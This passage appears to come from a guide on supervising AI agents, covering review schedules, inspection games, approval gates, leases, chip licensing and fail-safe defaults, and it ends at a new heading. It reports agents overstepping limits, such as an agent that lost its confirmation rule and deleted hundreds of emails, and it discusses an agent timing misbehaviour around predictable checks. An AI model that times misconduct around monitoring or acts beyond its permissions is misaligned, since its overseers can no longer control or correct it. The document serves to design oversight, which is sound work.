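Nobody knows in advance which runs will go badly, so Wang and colleagues built a schedule that adapts. It starts with a check after five steps and adds two steps to the interval whenever the monitor finds no serious problem, up to a maximum of 20. After a serious problem, it goes back to five. With a weaker coding agent, which solved 17% of the tasks alone, the results were as follows:

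| Schedule | Checks per task | Tasks solved |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Every 3 steps | 12.45 | 45.67% |
| Every 5 steps | 8.03 | 42.00% |
| Every 7 steps | 5.07 | 33.33% |
| Adaptive | 5.90 | 42.33% |

The adaptive schedule did as well as checking every five steps, and used about a quarter fewer checks. Checking every three steps led to slightly more solved tasks than the adaptive schedule, but the difference was not statistically significant.

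Getting the same result with fewer checks would be even more valuable with human reviewers, whose time is expensive. The step counts don't apply to human reviewers, though. A software monitor can check every few steps all night, but a person would lose concentration. Some of the improvement must also come from a stronger model's advice.

### Reviewing a share of the actions

A company can also let some actions through and review the others. Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, model this choice. Let a be the share of actions that the agent takes without review, c the cost of reviewing one action, and h the harm expected from one unreviewed action taken on its own. The average cost per action is

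c(1 − a) + ha(1 + βa).

The term βa accounts for errors that spread through other unreviewed actions. If errors don't spread (β = 0), the company should review everything when h is greater than c and nothing when h is less than c. If errors do spread and h is less than c, the best share of actions to leave unreviewed is (c − h)/(2βh), capped at 100%.

With β = 1.5 and harm at 30% of the review cost, the agent should take 78% of its actions freely. That share drops to 8% if harm rises to 80% of the review cost, and to zero once harm exceeds the review cost. The book describes the harm in the first case as "a third", but an exact third would give 67%. Choosing 78% instead of 67% would raise the cost by less than 1%.

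The model is useful mainly for showing that harm should be measured against the cost of a review, and that some review can be worthwhile even when a typical error costs less than a check. According to the paper, nobody has estimated the model's parameters. λ and h in the hourly formula have not been estimated either. A company could begin to estimate these values by recording what each review finds and how much the damage cost.

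### Where the formulas fail

The hourly formula assumes that every review catches any error present. If each review has only a 50% chance of catching an error, independently of earlier reviews, the error survives for one and a half intervals on average instead of half an interval. The best interval in the example then falls from an hour to 35 minutes, and the total cost rises from $40 to $69 an hour.

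Checking more often helps only if a later review can catch what an earlier one missed. A reviewer who sees only "3,900 duplicates merged" will not discover, even on the fifth reading, that two different people named Maria Santos were merged. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites an experiment in which 36 people overseeing a coding agent felt confident while missing hidden defects, because they ran generic checks. Zhao and colleagues prove that repeating independent checks reduces the share of errors among accepted work only if each check approves wrong work less often than right work, so a reviewer who approves everything adds nothing at any interval. In such cases, money is better spent on giving reviewers better evidence than on having them check more often.

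**Rare, enormous losses.** Suppose an error happens once in 100,000 hours but does $4 million of harm an hour. The product λh is still $40, so the formula again gives an interval of one hour. The average hourly cost is also the same, but now there is almost no cost for years and then a loss of about $2 million, which could bankrupt a small company.

The company also can't know such a rate from experience. Even after 10,000 hours without an accident, the true rate could plausibly be 30 times higher than one per 100,000 hours. It is safer to ignore the error rate and start from the largest loss the company can bear. If that is $500,000, an error that costs $4 million an hour can last at most seven and a half minutes. The interval has to be shorter than that, to leave time to review the system's actions and stop it.

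The formula assumes that harm builds up gradually. When an error does all its damage at once and nobody can undo it, as at PocketOS, reviews add work to the calculation without reducing harm, so the calculated optimum is never to check. Such errors need an approval gate instead.

*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* recommends placing human checkpoints where evidence shows that intervention can still change the outcome. It also warns that if the agent keeps working while it waits for an answer, it may build on an action that is later rejected.

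Many actions fall in between because they can be undone only for a limited time. A bank may let a customer cancel a payment until 5 p.m., and a storage service may keep deleted files for seven days. The deadline for undoing such an action should determine when it is reviewed. A review at 4 p.m. catches the day's wrong payments while the customer can still cancel them. A four-hour schedule includes a 4 p.m. review only if it happens to start at the right time, such as noon. If it started at 10 a.m., the afternoon reviews would be at 2 p.m. and 6 p.m., and a wrong payment made at 3 p.m. would be found too late to cancel.

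### Checks that the agent can anticipate

All these calculations assume that errors happen regardless of the inspection schedule. That assumption fails if whoever is being inspected can choose when to misbehave. A restaurant that knows the health inspector comes on the first Monday of the month can clean on Sunday. An AI system may or may not have a reason to behave like this, but the schedule should allow for the possibility.

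Game theorists study the problem as an inspection game, in which one side chooses when to inspect and the other chooses when to break a rule. Suppose an agent works for eight hours, the company can inspect only two of them, and misconduct is visible only in the hour when it happens. If the company always inspects the third and sixth hours, an agent that knows this can misbehave undetected in the other six. If the company picks two hours at random, each hour has a 25% chance of inspection, and knowing the method doesn't help the agent find a safe hour.

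No plan protects the least protected hour better than one that gives every hour an equal chance of inspection. Two inspections spread over eight hours give an average chance of 25% per hour, so raising the chance in one hour lowers it in another, and the system would choose the hour with the lowest chance. Inspectors randomise because any pattern leaves some hours less likely to be inspected than others.

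The same reasoning applies to what the reviewer looks at. In an example from Darapaneni and colleagues, an auditor inspects 8 of a company's 20 controls each year and spots a fault in an inspected control 80% of the time. The chance of finding any given fault is then 32% in one audit and about 69% over three. These figures assume that the auditor picks the eight controls at random each year. If the auditor always inspected the same eight, the audits would never find a fault in the other twelve.

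Random timing matters less when the harness keeps a complete log that the agent cannot change, because a review at a known time can still cover everything since the previous review. Surprise checks are most valuable for things the log doesn't capture, such as the state of a system in the middle of a task.

Random checks also let accidental errors last longer. Suppose the company checks at completely random moments, averaging one check every T hours. The expected wait for the next check is always T, however long ago the last one was, so an accidental error lasts for T on average, instead of T/2 with evenly spaced checks. In the running example, the best average interval becomes 42 minutes, and the total cost rises from $40 to $57 an hour. Some gaps can also be very long, which breaks any rule about the maximum time between checks.

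A compromise is to make one check at a random minute within each hour. This costs about $43 an hour in the example, and the gap between checks never reaches two hours, so it would satisfy the two-hour limit on the database agent. The timing is still partly predictable, because after a check at five past the hour, the agent could count on nearly an hour without another. A few extra checks at completely random times would remove that certainty, as long as the agent cannot read the schedule.

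## Where the limit is enforced

A schedule of checks has no effect unless something stops the agent when a check is due. The rule could be a sentence in the agent's instructions, a setting in the harness, a restriction in the database, a limit on the model provider's servers or a counter in the chip.

| Where the limit is | Who can change it | What it can act on | If the agent forgets or misreads the rule |
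| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Instructions | Anyone whose text reaches the agent | Anything the agent has read | Nothing else stops the action |
| Harness | The developer, and often the user | Each proposed action | The harness still holds the action |
| Permissions of the database or other system | That system's administrator | The operation and the records it affects | The system rejects the operation |
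| Provider's servers | The model's provider | Text going into and out of the model | The provider can still cut off the model |
| Chip | Whoever signs the chip's licences | The amount of computing | The chip still halts when its allowance runs out |

The agent has less influence over the limits further down the table, but the last two are too crude for most rules. A chip only measures the amount of computation, so it can't protect customers with unresolved complaints the way an instruction can. For everyday work, the harness and the database's permissions are usually the best places for a limit.

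### A forgotten instruction

In February 2026, Summer Yue, who works on AI alignment at Meta, told an agent to confirm before acting on her email. The agent ran on OpenClaw, software for personal AI agents, and had worked in a test inbox for weeks. In the real inbox, it lost the instruction and started deleting emails, according to Goldman's *AI agents that do your work while you sleep sound great* (2026). OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026) puts the loss at hundreds of emails.

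Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* attributes the lost instruction to compaction. A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, known as its context window. When a long task fills the window, the harness typically has the model summarize the text, then discards the original and continues from the summary, so any rule missing from the summary is lost. If the test inbox was too small to fill the window, weeks of testing would not have revealed the problem.

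In *Lost in Context Compaction*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) recreated the situation with an agent running gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI model that anyone can download. They asked the agent to suggest emails for deletion but not to act until told. After compaction, they sent a message such as "continue", which did not authorise deletion. They ran 100 sessions, combining each of 20 random starting points with each of five versions of that message.

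The agent deleted no emails before compaction, but it deleted emails in 30 of the 100 sessions afterwards. The summary kept the rule in 25 sessions and lost it in the other 75. The agent deleted emails in two of the sessions where the rule was kept (8%) and 28 of those where it was lost (37%). When the researchers repeated the rule in the first message after compaction, the agent still deleted emails in 13 of 100 sessions. So the loss of the rule from the summary explains most of the deletions, but an agent can also break a rule that is still in its context.

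More capable models lose rules too. Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, gave agents long programming tasks with three rules against cheating, such as a ban on using the internet. On average, about one of the three rules was missing after the first summary and about two after the tenth. The agents could reread their own files to recover the goal and their progress, but the rules existed only in the context.

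Among the models that compacted regularly, more frequent compaction made little difference to the task scores of the two with the largest context windows, so a reviewer who looks only at the finished work may not notice that the agent has lost its rules. In real coding sessions, Salle and colleagues found that summaries dropped instructions about how to work (such as "confirm first") or what to leave alone about six times as often as descriptions of what to build.

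One remedy is to store the rules separately and add them back after every summary. In a wider set of tests by Wang and colleagues, ordinary summaries kept only 17% of such rules on average, while separate storage kept over 90%. Separate storage takes little work and is worth using for rules that only the model can apply, such as a preference for polite emails. For deletions, the harness should withhold the delete tool until a person approves. If the agent loses the rule, the worst it can do is send a request that the person rejects.

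### Instruction files that loosen oversight

An agent that remembers its instructions may still receive others that contradict them. Many agents load "skills", reusable files of instructions for tasks such as publishing a new version of a program. People copy these files widely, so a single line in one can affect agents at many companies.

Sanko and Tian (2026), in *When Skills Tell Agents Not to Ask*, studied 1.53 million English-language skills from public GitHub repositories. They split the files into sentences, bullet points, table cells and lines of code, then searched for 36 word patterns associated with oversight, which gave them 1.37 million candidates. Many had to be interpreted in context. For example, "push without confirmation" loosens oversight as an instruction but tightens it under the heading "Never".

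The researchers labelled 2,097 candidates by hand and trained a classifier to label the rest. As a check, an AI model independently labelled 1,000 of the hand-labelled candidates. About 5.8% of the skills contained an instruction that loosened oversight, and 16.9% contained one that tightened it.

In the hand-labelled sample, a third of the loosening instructions used settings that suppress permission prompts. Another 27% told the agent not to ask for confirmation, and 16% told it to keep going where it might otherwise stop. About 70% of the loosening instructions applied unconditionally. An author may reasonably skip confirmations on a test machine, but an unconditional instruction also applies when someone else's agent is working on live customer data.

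Skills that ran shell code (commands to the operating system) or installed software had about 1.8 times the odds of containing an instruction that loosened oversight, compared with other skills that had the same amount of oversight language. They did not have more instructions tightening oversight to compensate. An unchecked mistake can also do the most damage in these skills.

The percentages are rough and probably too low, because the classifier found 61% of the loosening instructions in a test set and the word search had already missed many others. The study measured what the files contain, not whether agents obey them. Most of the loosening instructions looked like conveniences, with no sign of malicious intent. Existing security scanners are designed to detect malice, and the better of the two that the researchers tested caught only 46% of the loosening instructions.

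The study's most useful distinction for designing a mandatory check is between checkpoints that the harness enforces and checkpoints that exist only as instructions. A skill can remove an instructed checkpoint by contradicting the instruction, but it can't remove an enforced one unless the harness lets the agent switch off the harness's prompts. Some harnesses do allow this, and a company should disable the option before it worries about the wording of its skills.

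Cleaning up the skills themselves may be easier than it appears. About 1% of the wordings (960) accounted for half of all the instructions in circulation that loosen oversight, and people who copied a skill rarely changed its oversight language. A few maintainers could therefore fix much of the problem by adding conditions to the originals.

### The harness and the database

A limit in the harness works even if the agent forgets it, but only if every action passes through the harness. If the agent can open the harness's settings file, or has the database password, the limit again relies on the agent's good behaviour. The settings and counts should therefore belong to a separate account, so that the agent can't change them, and preferably sit on a separate machine.

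Keeping safety rules in a layer separate from the agent also makes them easier to maintain. Qin, Luan and colleagues (2026) make this case for robots in *Harnessing Embodied Agents*. When the rules are scattered through prompts and control code, engineers have trouble auditing them or adapting them to a new setting. An action that is harmless in a simulation, for example, may need approval in a room full of people. With a separate layer, engineers can change the rules for each setting without changing the agent.

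The harness can still misjudge what an action will do. A command to run a script called "cleanup" gives little indication of which records the script changes. The database receives the actual operation, so if the agent's account has no right to delete customer records, the database rejects the deletion whether it comes from the agent directly, a script or a sub-agent. PocketOS lacked this protection because its agent's credentials were too broad.

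Database permissions are often crude. An account allowed to correct one address can usually change every address in the table. The database is a good place to enforce absolute prohibitions, but the harness is better for limits that depend on running totals or a person's decision.

### An external gate, step by step

Suppose the database agent wants to remove customer 48213, whose account closed in March. A gate outside the agent could work as follows:

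1. The agent proposes the deletion in a structured request that names the operation and the customer. It has no credentials that would let it delete the record itself.
2. The harness adds the request to its counts and classifies it, using the request itself and not the agent's description of it. The company's list of irreversible actions includes deletions, so this one needs approval.
3. The harness holds the request and saves an exact copy. Meanwhile, the agent can do work that doesn't depend on the answer.
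4. A reviewer reads the request next to the customer's record, which the harness has fetched from the database, and approves or rejects it.
5. If the reviewer approves, an approval server issues a permission for this deletion only. The permission works once and expires after, say, ten minutes.
6. A separate program, which holds the necessary credentials, checks that the permission matches the saved request and deletes the record.
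7. That program records the request, the decision, the reviewer's name and the result in a log that the agent cannot edit.

The gate grants a narrow permission in step 5, so permission for customer 48213 doesn't cover customer 48214. After a vague "yes, go ahead" in a chat window, the agent would have to work out how much the reviewer meant to approve, and it might reasonably conclude that the answer covers every account that closed in March.

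One approval can cover a batch of deletions if it lists every record. A reviewer might approve deleting the records of 50 named customers after examining those of ten of the customers, which is much faster than giving 50 separate approvals. Approving a list is also safer than approving a rule such as "closed accounts", because the list can't grow after the approval.

The record can change while a request awaits review. If the customer reopens the account at 9 a.m. and the reviewer approves the deletion at 9:05 using an older copy, the system deletes an active account even though the gate worked as designed. The program in step 6 should compare the current record with the version the reviewer saw and return the request if they differ.

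The log should include rejected requests as well as approved ones, since a series of rejections may be the first sign that an agent has misunderstood its task. The program should also make an entry just before it acts, so that if it crashes halfway through, the engineers will know which record to inspect.

Qin and colleagues tested a similar design on simulated robots. The design checked each action beforehand, monitored it while it ran and allowed a human to override it. Across 1,000 randomised trials, it intercepted 96.2% of unauthorised actions, and other systems that checked actions beforehand did just as well. When conditions changed after an action had started, robots without the monitoring always continued unsafely, while robots with it did so in 22.2% of cases. The exact rates may not carry over to real robots, but the results suggest that approval at the start isn't enough for actions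 that take a long time.

### Leases and short-lived credentials

Approving actions one at a time makes sense for deletions, but nobody can approve 2,000 merges an hour. For routine work, the company can give the agent a lease, a permission that expires at a set time unless someone renews it.

In practice, a lease is often a short-lived credential. A server issues the credential, which states what its holder may do and until when, and signs it so that any alteration can be detected. The agent's harness sends the credential with each operation. The database checks the signature, compares the expiry time with its own clock, and rejects the operation if the credential has expired.

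A lease expires at a set time, unlike an ordinary password, which works until someone cancels it. A lease that runs until midnight will end then even if the reviewer falls asleep at 11 p.m. The company has to plan separately for tasks that are unsafe to stop suddenly.

A lease counts as human oversight only if a human renews it. Much software renews its credentials automatically, which shows only that the program is still running. For a mandatory check, the issuing server should renew the lease only after a human completes the review, and the agent should have no account on that server.

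The lease and the credential can have different lengths. Suppose a reviewer grants a two-hour lease, during which the server issues a new credential every five minutes. The reviewer is needed only once every two hours. But if someone cancels the lease after 20 minutes, the server stops issuing credentials and the agent loses access within five minutes. With a single two-hour credential, the agent might keep its access for another hour and 40 minutes. However, short credentials make the agent depend on the issuing server, so an outage of more than five minutes will interrupt its work.

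A lease can also fail to stop work already under way. Many systems check a credential only when an operation begins, so if the lease expires at midnight, a script that starts at 11:59 p.m. can run well past the limit. The database should end open sessions when the lease expires. Sub-agents' credentials should expire no later than the main agent's, or the sub-agents can continue the work after the main agent loses access.

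Even a perfectly enforced lease limits only time, so the agent still needs an action cap.

### The model provider's servers

Most companies use a model that runs on the servers of a provider such as Anthropic or OpenAI. The provider can therefore stop an agent by refusing its next request, even if the company's harness is faulty. It can also cap usage or suspend the account. The company's engineers can also cut off the agent at the provider by cancelling the key that identifies the company's requests.

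The provider receives the text of the conversation, but it can't check whether the harness carried out a deletion, or whether "customer 48213" is a real person or a test record. Cutting off the model doesn't stop a script that the agent has already started. And if a company downloads a model and runs it on its own machines, there is no provider that can cut off the model.

### Chips that need a renewed licence

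All the limits so far depend on the company operating the agent wanting them to work. Some researchers have proposed putting a limit in the AI chips, where it could also bind an operator who would prefer to remove it. The chip would run only with a licence that its owner must renew periodically. Researchers call this offline licensing, because the owner can load the licence without connecting the chip to the internet.

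*Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* (Petrie, 2024) describes a simple version. A regulator issues a licence, which is a small file containing the chip's identity, a licence number and an allowance of clock cycles, the basic ticks by which a chip works. The regulator signs the file with a secret key. The chip checks the signature and confirms that the licence is meant for it and has not been used before. It then counts down the allowance as it works. At zero it halts and checks for another licence, and it cannot compute anything without one.

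Petrie's sample licence allows 10^15 clock cycles. A chip running at 1.7 billion cycles a second would use that up in just under a week. To stop the chip, the regulator would only have to withhold the next licence. A database lease works on the same principle, except that it limits time rather than the amount of computing.

*Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), from the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), proposes another version, in which a dedicated security module would block a chip that lacks an up-to-date licence. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes chips that could slow down instead of stopping. It draws on earlier work by Kulp, a researcher at the RAND Corporation, that divides such a system into licences, meters and a way to restrict the chip.

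These proposals are mainly meant to control who can use large amounts of computing, especially for training powerful models. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) calls offline licensing a "pause button" that governments could use after the chips are in place. Offline licensing would be a poor way to supervise the database agent because the chip can't distinguish a bad merge from a good one, a week is much too long between checks, and halting the chip would interrupt everyone else using it.

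The pause might also take effect slowly. If an owner has four one-week licences in reserve when the regulator stops issuing them, the chip can run for up to five more weeks. Petrie suggests that regulators could require proof that an owner has used earlier licences before issuing more. Shorter licences would also help, but they would need renewing more often.

**Security.** Chip security usually protects the owner from outsiders, but here the attacker may be the owner, who has physical possession of the chip. CNAS notes that current AI chips have many of the necessary features, but these aren't designed to withstand a well-funded attacker with physical access. It estimated that leading firms would need 18 months to four years to build adequate protection. An intermediate step would be to make tampering leave visible evidence, which works only if someone inspects the chips. Petrie thought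 a weaker version could reach existing chips through a software update within a year, but more than a year later O'Gara and colleagues still described research on AI chip licensing as "nascent".

The extra components may cost little compared with an AI chip, but interruptions could cost more. If each chip had a one-in-a-million chance per hour of halting by mistake, a cluster of 100,000 chips would have a false halt about every ten hours. One missing chip can hold up a training run that uses all of them. Delay is also a problem, because each year manufacturers sell more chips without the mechanism, and a licensing system might not reach those chips.

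**Abuse of power.** Whoever controls the licences can shut down other people's computers. A government could use that power against a foreign rival or a domestic critic, and a thief who stole the signing key could issue licences to anyone. Petrie proposes requiring signatures from several regulators, for example two-thirds of them. This protects well against theft and against a single regulator that approves too much, but less well against regulators that refuse too much. If two of three regulators must sign, any two can halt every chip by not signing, and if all three must sign, one can. Because a higher threshold for renewal makes a shutdown easier, the countries involved would have to decide whether they fear improper licences or improper shutdowns more.

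Chip licences already exist commercially. O'Gara and colleagues point to Intel On Demand, which requires customers to buy a licence to unlock certain functions of a chip. This shows the basic mechanism can work with cooperative customers, but gives little evidence of how it would hold up against a government.

In the United States, legislators have concentrated on chip smuggling. In 2025 Representative Bill Foster told Reuters about plans for a bill that would track exported chips and prevent unlicensed ones from starting up. The Chip Security Act, which Foster co-sponsors, is narrower. According to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), it would require a way to verify where chips are, through inspections, statements by companies or signals from the chips. The Semiconductor Industry Association called the tracking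 requirements "potentially infeasible", but Foster says that representatives of Nvidia, the largest maker of AI chips and a member of the association, privately said they could track the chips.

In early December 2026 Congress was still negotiating whether to include the Chip Security Act in its annual defence bill. Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, had just backed a group of bills restricting chip sales to China (Political Wire, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*, 2026). The version of the act that a House committee passed in March would give the government up to a year to require a mechanism for detecting illegal diversion (quoted in Rehman, *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, 2026). Periodic audits could satisfy that requirement, so the act could become law without any chip having to stop when a licence runs out.

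## What happens when nobody answers

The database agent reaches its two-hour limit at midnight. The harness halts it and sends a review request to the engineer on call, who is asleep. The company should have decided before the run what happens next, because otherwise the software's default applies, which is often to wait. AWS lists approval steps with no timeout or fallback among common mistakes, since an agent can stall indefinitely when reviewers are away.

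A system's fail-safe default is the state it enters by itself when no human responds or when a part fails. The database agent has five possible defaults. At 2,000 merges an hour, it has made about 4,000 by midnight and would make another 12,000 by 6 a.m. if it continued.

| Default | The data at 6 a.m. | Main drawback |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Stop and end the run | 4,000 merges made | Someone has to start the task again |
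| Hold, keeping the agent's place | 4,000 merges made | The data may change during the wait |
| Continue with fewer powers | 4,000 merges made, up to 12,000 proposed | A long list to review in the morning |
| Undo the unreviewed work | As it was at 10 p.m. | Loses two hours of mostly good work |
| Pass the request to another person | Depends on the answer | That person may be absent too, or know too little |

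Holding is usually better than stopping. Both leave the same records in the table, but after a hold the agent can carry on from merge 4,001, while after a stop a new run has to work out what the old one did. During a hold, however, the agent must either keep its records locked, which prevents the sales team from editing them at 8 a.m., or release them and reread them before it continues.

To reduce the agent's powers at midnight, the harness stops it from changing the table but still lets it read records and write proposals to a separate file. If the agent has adopted a bad matching rule, the errors now appear in a list of proposals instead of the customer data, and the reviewer can reject every merge based on a shared phone number. This is probably the best default for the database, because finding duplicates takes the agent most of the night and a script can apply an approved list quickly.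 The agent still needs a spending cap, and the harness should block outgoing messages to prevent leaks.

Undoing the agent's work makes sense when unreviewed changes are worse than no changes, for instance if a billing program will read the table at 5 a.m. But the undo is itself a mass change that nobody is watching. If a customer placed an order at 11:30 p.m. under a merged record, splitting that record could leave the order with the wrong person. Ordinary, tested software, rather than the agent, should run the undo.

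Passing the request on means giving the first engineer, say, ten minutes to answer, then trying a second engineer and then a manager. If each independently answers 80% of the time, all three fail to answer only 0.8% of the time. The real figure will be higher, because a public holiday or a broken paging service affects all three at once. The system therefore still needs one of the other defaults for when nobody in the chain answers.

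It also needs a rule for late answers. If the second engineer rejects the work at 12:15 and the first wakes up and approves it at 12:20, the approval shouldn't count. The simplest rule is that each handover cancels the previous person's right to answer. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* describes a similar precaution for agents. When a job passes to a new agent, it gets a new number, and the system holding the data rejects any change that carries the old one. Without this check, an agent that restarts after a long hold could resume a job that another agent has taken over.

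### Treating silence as approval

A company in a hurry may prefer to let the agent continue at full power unless somebody objects, but that turns the mandatory check back into an optional override.

Continuing without a review can also cost more than stopping. Suppose, as before, that the agent makes one error every ten hours and each error causes $400 of harm an hour. After t hours without a review, about 0.1t errors are causing harm, so continuing costs about 40t dollars an hour, or $80 an hour at midnight, two hours after the last review. If an hour's delay costs the company less than $80, the agent should halt at once. If the table has to be ready for a product launch and each hour of delay costs $200, continuing starts to cost more than stopping at 3 a.m., five hours after the last review. The hourly harm keeps growing while the hourly cost of delay stays the same, so even a company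 with an urgent deadline should eventually stop the agent.

When a request to approve a deletion times out, the system should treat that as a refusal, however urgent the task is, because the harm from a deletion happens all at once.

### When half-finished work is the worst result

Suppose the employee also wants to give every customer a new number in a longer format. The agent changes the customer table first and the orders table second. If the harness halts it between the two, every order points to a customer number that no longer exists. The company would have been better off if the agent had finished or never started.

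For small changes, databases solve this with transactions, groups of changes that take effect completely or not at all. If the harness stops the agent partway through, the database restores the earlier state. But a transaction covering 200,000 records could lock the tables for hours, so for a big change the agent can build renumbered copies of both tables and switch to them in one step. A halt before the switch leaves the live data untouched.

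The system can also work in batches that each leave the data usable, for example by changing a customer's record and all of that customer's orders together. The harness must then start a batch only if it can finish before the time limit. If a batch takes ten minutes and the limit is midnight, the last one has to start by 11:50 p.m.

None of this helps with changes outside the database. Suppose the agent asks a bank to refund $40 to a customer and the harness halts it before the bank replies. When the agent resumes, it can't tell whether the bank has paid. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* describes a remedy in which the system records the operation under an identifier before sending it and reuses that identifier for any retry. The bank can then return the earlier result instead of paying twice. If the bank doesn't recognise such identifiers, a person has to compare the accounts.

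Some tasks can't be paused safely. An aircraft can't stop in mid-air, so if the pilot stops responding, an emergency system that Garmin introduced in 2019 flies to the nearest airport and lands. An agent's equivalent would be a short closing procedure that engineers have written and tested in advance. The agent shouldn't be the one to decide that interrupting it is unsafe, because it could then extend its own permission at any time.

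### Work that continues while a request waits

At 11 p.m. the agent asks to remove 300 customers "who have gone". The harness correctly holds the deletion for review. Meanwhile, the agent assumes the request will be approved, so it drops the 300 from the mailing list and sends the list to a printing firm at 11:40. The reviewer refuses the request at 7 a.m., which keeps the customers in the database but comes too late to stop the wrong list from reaching the printer.

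Later work that depends on the request also makes it harder to refuse. By morning, a refusal means discarding that work, and approval has no visible downside yet. A reviewer who would have refused at 11 p.m. might well approve at 7 a.m.

The harness can prevent much of this by freezing the records that a pending request covers. The agent could then neither delete the 300 customers nor leave them off a mailing list, but it could still correct other addresses. Freezing works only for connections that appear in the records, so the harness won't detect a sales forecast that relies on the agent's assumption about which customers have "gone". A limit on unanswered requests, perhaps three, would at least limit how far the agent builds on unconfirmed assumptions.

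Each request should also expire. The agent can resubmit it in the morning with current data, but it should not resubmit every ten minutes through the night, because the engineer will learn to silence the phone.

### Pedals that detect a driver

Railways have dealt with unresponsive drivers for about a century. A dead man's switch requires continuous pressure, whereas a vigilance device requires a new response at intervals. In the common version of the German Sifa, the driver holds a pedal down for up to 30 seconds and must then release it briefly. If the driver doesn't, a light comes on, then a buzzer sounds for a few seconds, and then the train brakes to a stop.

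The difference mattered in Australia in 2003. Sydney's Tangara trains had a dead man's pedal and a twist grip, but no vigilance device. The driver had to keep at least one of the two controls engaged. Pressing the pedal too lightly or too hard would trigger the emergency brake.

On 31 January, at about 7:13 a.m., a four-car Tangara train left Waterfall station, south of Sydney, with 47 passengers, a driver and a guard. The NSW Ministry of Transport's *Waterfall Railway Safety Investigation* found that the driver very probably became incapacitated soon afterwards. A separate government inquiry concluded that the cause was a sudden cardiac arrest, according to NSW State Archives' *Special Commission of Inquiry into the Waterfall Rail Accident*. The train kept accelerating at full power. It entered a curve with a 60 km/h limit at about 117 km/h, overturned and hit a rock cutting. The driver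 and six passengers died.

The driver weighed about 118 kg. Investigators put police volunteers of the same build in a simulator and found that the weight of their legs alone could hold the pedal in the middle position. Measurements on the trains help explain why. Engaging the pedal took a force equal to the weight of 8.5 to 10 kg, but keeping it engaged took only 4 to 5.5 kg, which a limp leg can supply. After the crash, the device on the wrecked train passed its functional tests. It had responded correctly to pressure that came from an unconscious driver.

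The State Rail Authority had known of the problem for more than 14 years. An instructor reported it in November 1988. The manufacturer first replied that it couldn't reproduce the effect, then accepted in 1991 that it was theoretically possible with a driver over 115 kg, but nobody fixed it. Some drivers also disabled the pedal on purpose by wedging a flag against it, and investigators found matching wear marks in all 29 of the other cars they sampled.

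The other safeguard was the guard at the back of the train, who could have called the driver or applied the emergency brake. But nobody had trained guards to recognise a speeding train, and some were reluctant to challenge a driver. Speeding was also common on that stretch. The guard realised the train was out of control only when it failed to brake at the usual place, which was too late. A company that names a backup reviewer without giving that person the training and authority to reject work has much the same safeguard.

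Other trains in New South Wales already had vigilance devices, and an analysis for the government's inquiry concluded that one would have prevented the crash. The NSW Ministry of Transport cautions that a train can become unsafe in less time than even the shortest vigilance cycle, so such a device can't fully replace a dead man's switch.

A regular response does not prove that a driver is alert. In East Germany, serious accidents happened when drivers fell asleep and the pedal still registered responses. The railway there introduced a Sifa that required the driver to acknowledge a light that came on at random times and distances.

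A reviewer can appear present without paying attention. A dashboard that shows the reviewer as "online" works like the Tangara pedal, since it detects only that a computer is logged in. A "continue" button that appears every two hours is closer to the ordinary Sifa, and a tired person can press it without reading anything. Asking a question about the work, such as which of two proposed merges the invoices support, would give better evidence of attention. The harness could vary the question each time so that the answer can't become a habit.

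### Drivers of assisted cars

Cars that steer themselves raise the same problem, because drivers tend to stop watching a system that works well. UNECE's *UN Regulation No 171* (2024), from the UN's Economic Commission for Europe, covers systems that assist with steering and speed while the driver remains responsible. The car has to monitor the driver's eyes and hands. Above 10 km/h, these are the latest times at which it must respond, counted from the moment the driver looks away or lets go:

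| Response | Eyes off the road | Hands off the wheel |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First warning | 5 seconds | 5 seconds, or 10 if the driver is watching the road |
| Stronger warning, with sound or vibration | 8 seconds | 15 or 20 seconds |
| Instruction to take direct control | 13 seconds | None required |
| Car begins an automatic stop | 18 seconds | 25 or 30 seconds |

At 120 km/h, a car covers 600 metres in 18 seconds. The older rules allowed much more time. *New Driver Monitoring Requirements for Assisted Driving* (Mütze, 2024) describes a first warning after 15 seconds without hands on the wheel, a sound after 30 seconds, and a system that switched itself off after a minute, in which a car at that speed covers two kilometres. Switching off the steering while the car is moving and the driver is unresponsive hardly leaves the car in a safe state, so the automatic stop is a real improvement.

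Mütze, of the European Transport Safety Council, still thought five seconds was too long to wait before the first eye warning, because glances of more than two seconds at least double the risk of a crash. He asked for a limit of 3.5 seconds, or preferably two, but the adopted rule kept five.

If a driver's inattention triggers more than one automatic stop, the system must stay off until the driver restarts the car. Companies could adopt a similar rule for AI agents. For example, a team that misses two overnight reviews in a month might be barred from running agents overnight until it has fixed its rota.

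The United Nations (2025) announced amendments that became binding on 26 September 2025. The amended text in the Official Journal of the European Union (2025) requires carmakers to guard against token responses, such as tapping the wheel without gripping it. But it lets cars stop asking drivers to hold the wheel on motorways at up to 130 km/h, which leaves the driver's eyes as the main evidence of attention. UNECE acknowledges in the regulation's introduction that monitoring can't directly detect a wandering mind.

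A UN committee adopted further amendments in June 2026 (UNECE, *Highlights from WP.29 AC.1, AC.2 and AC.3 (June 2026)*, 2026). During the drafting, Norway welcomed the stricter monitoring but worried that more hands-off driving would bring driver assistance too close to automation (UNECE, *UN R171*, 2026).

UN Regulation 157 covers automated lane keeping, in which the driver may stop watching the road while the car drives itself. The car therefore has to give the driver time to return. When it approaches a situation it can't handle, it issues a handover request and keeps driving. If the driver doesn't take over, the car performs a minimum-risk manoeuvre, which normally means slowing to a stop with the hazard lights on.

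The overnight agent is more like this car than the assisted one, because nobody is supposed to be watching it between checks. It should also ask for its review early. If the harness pages the engineer at 11:40 p.m. for a midnight review, the engineer has 20 minutes to wake up and open the log while the agent is still working within its permission.

### The price of stopping

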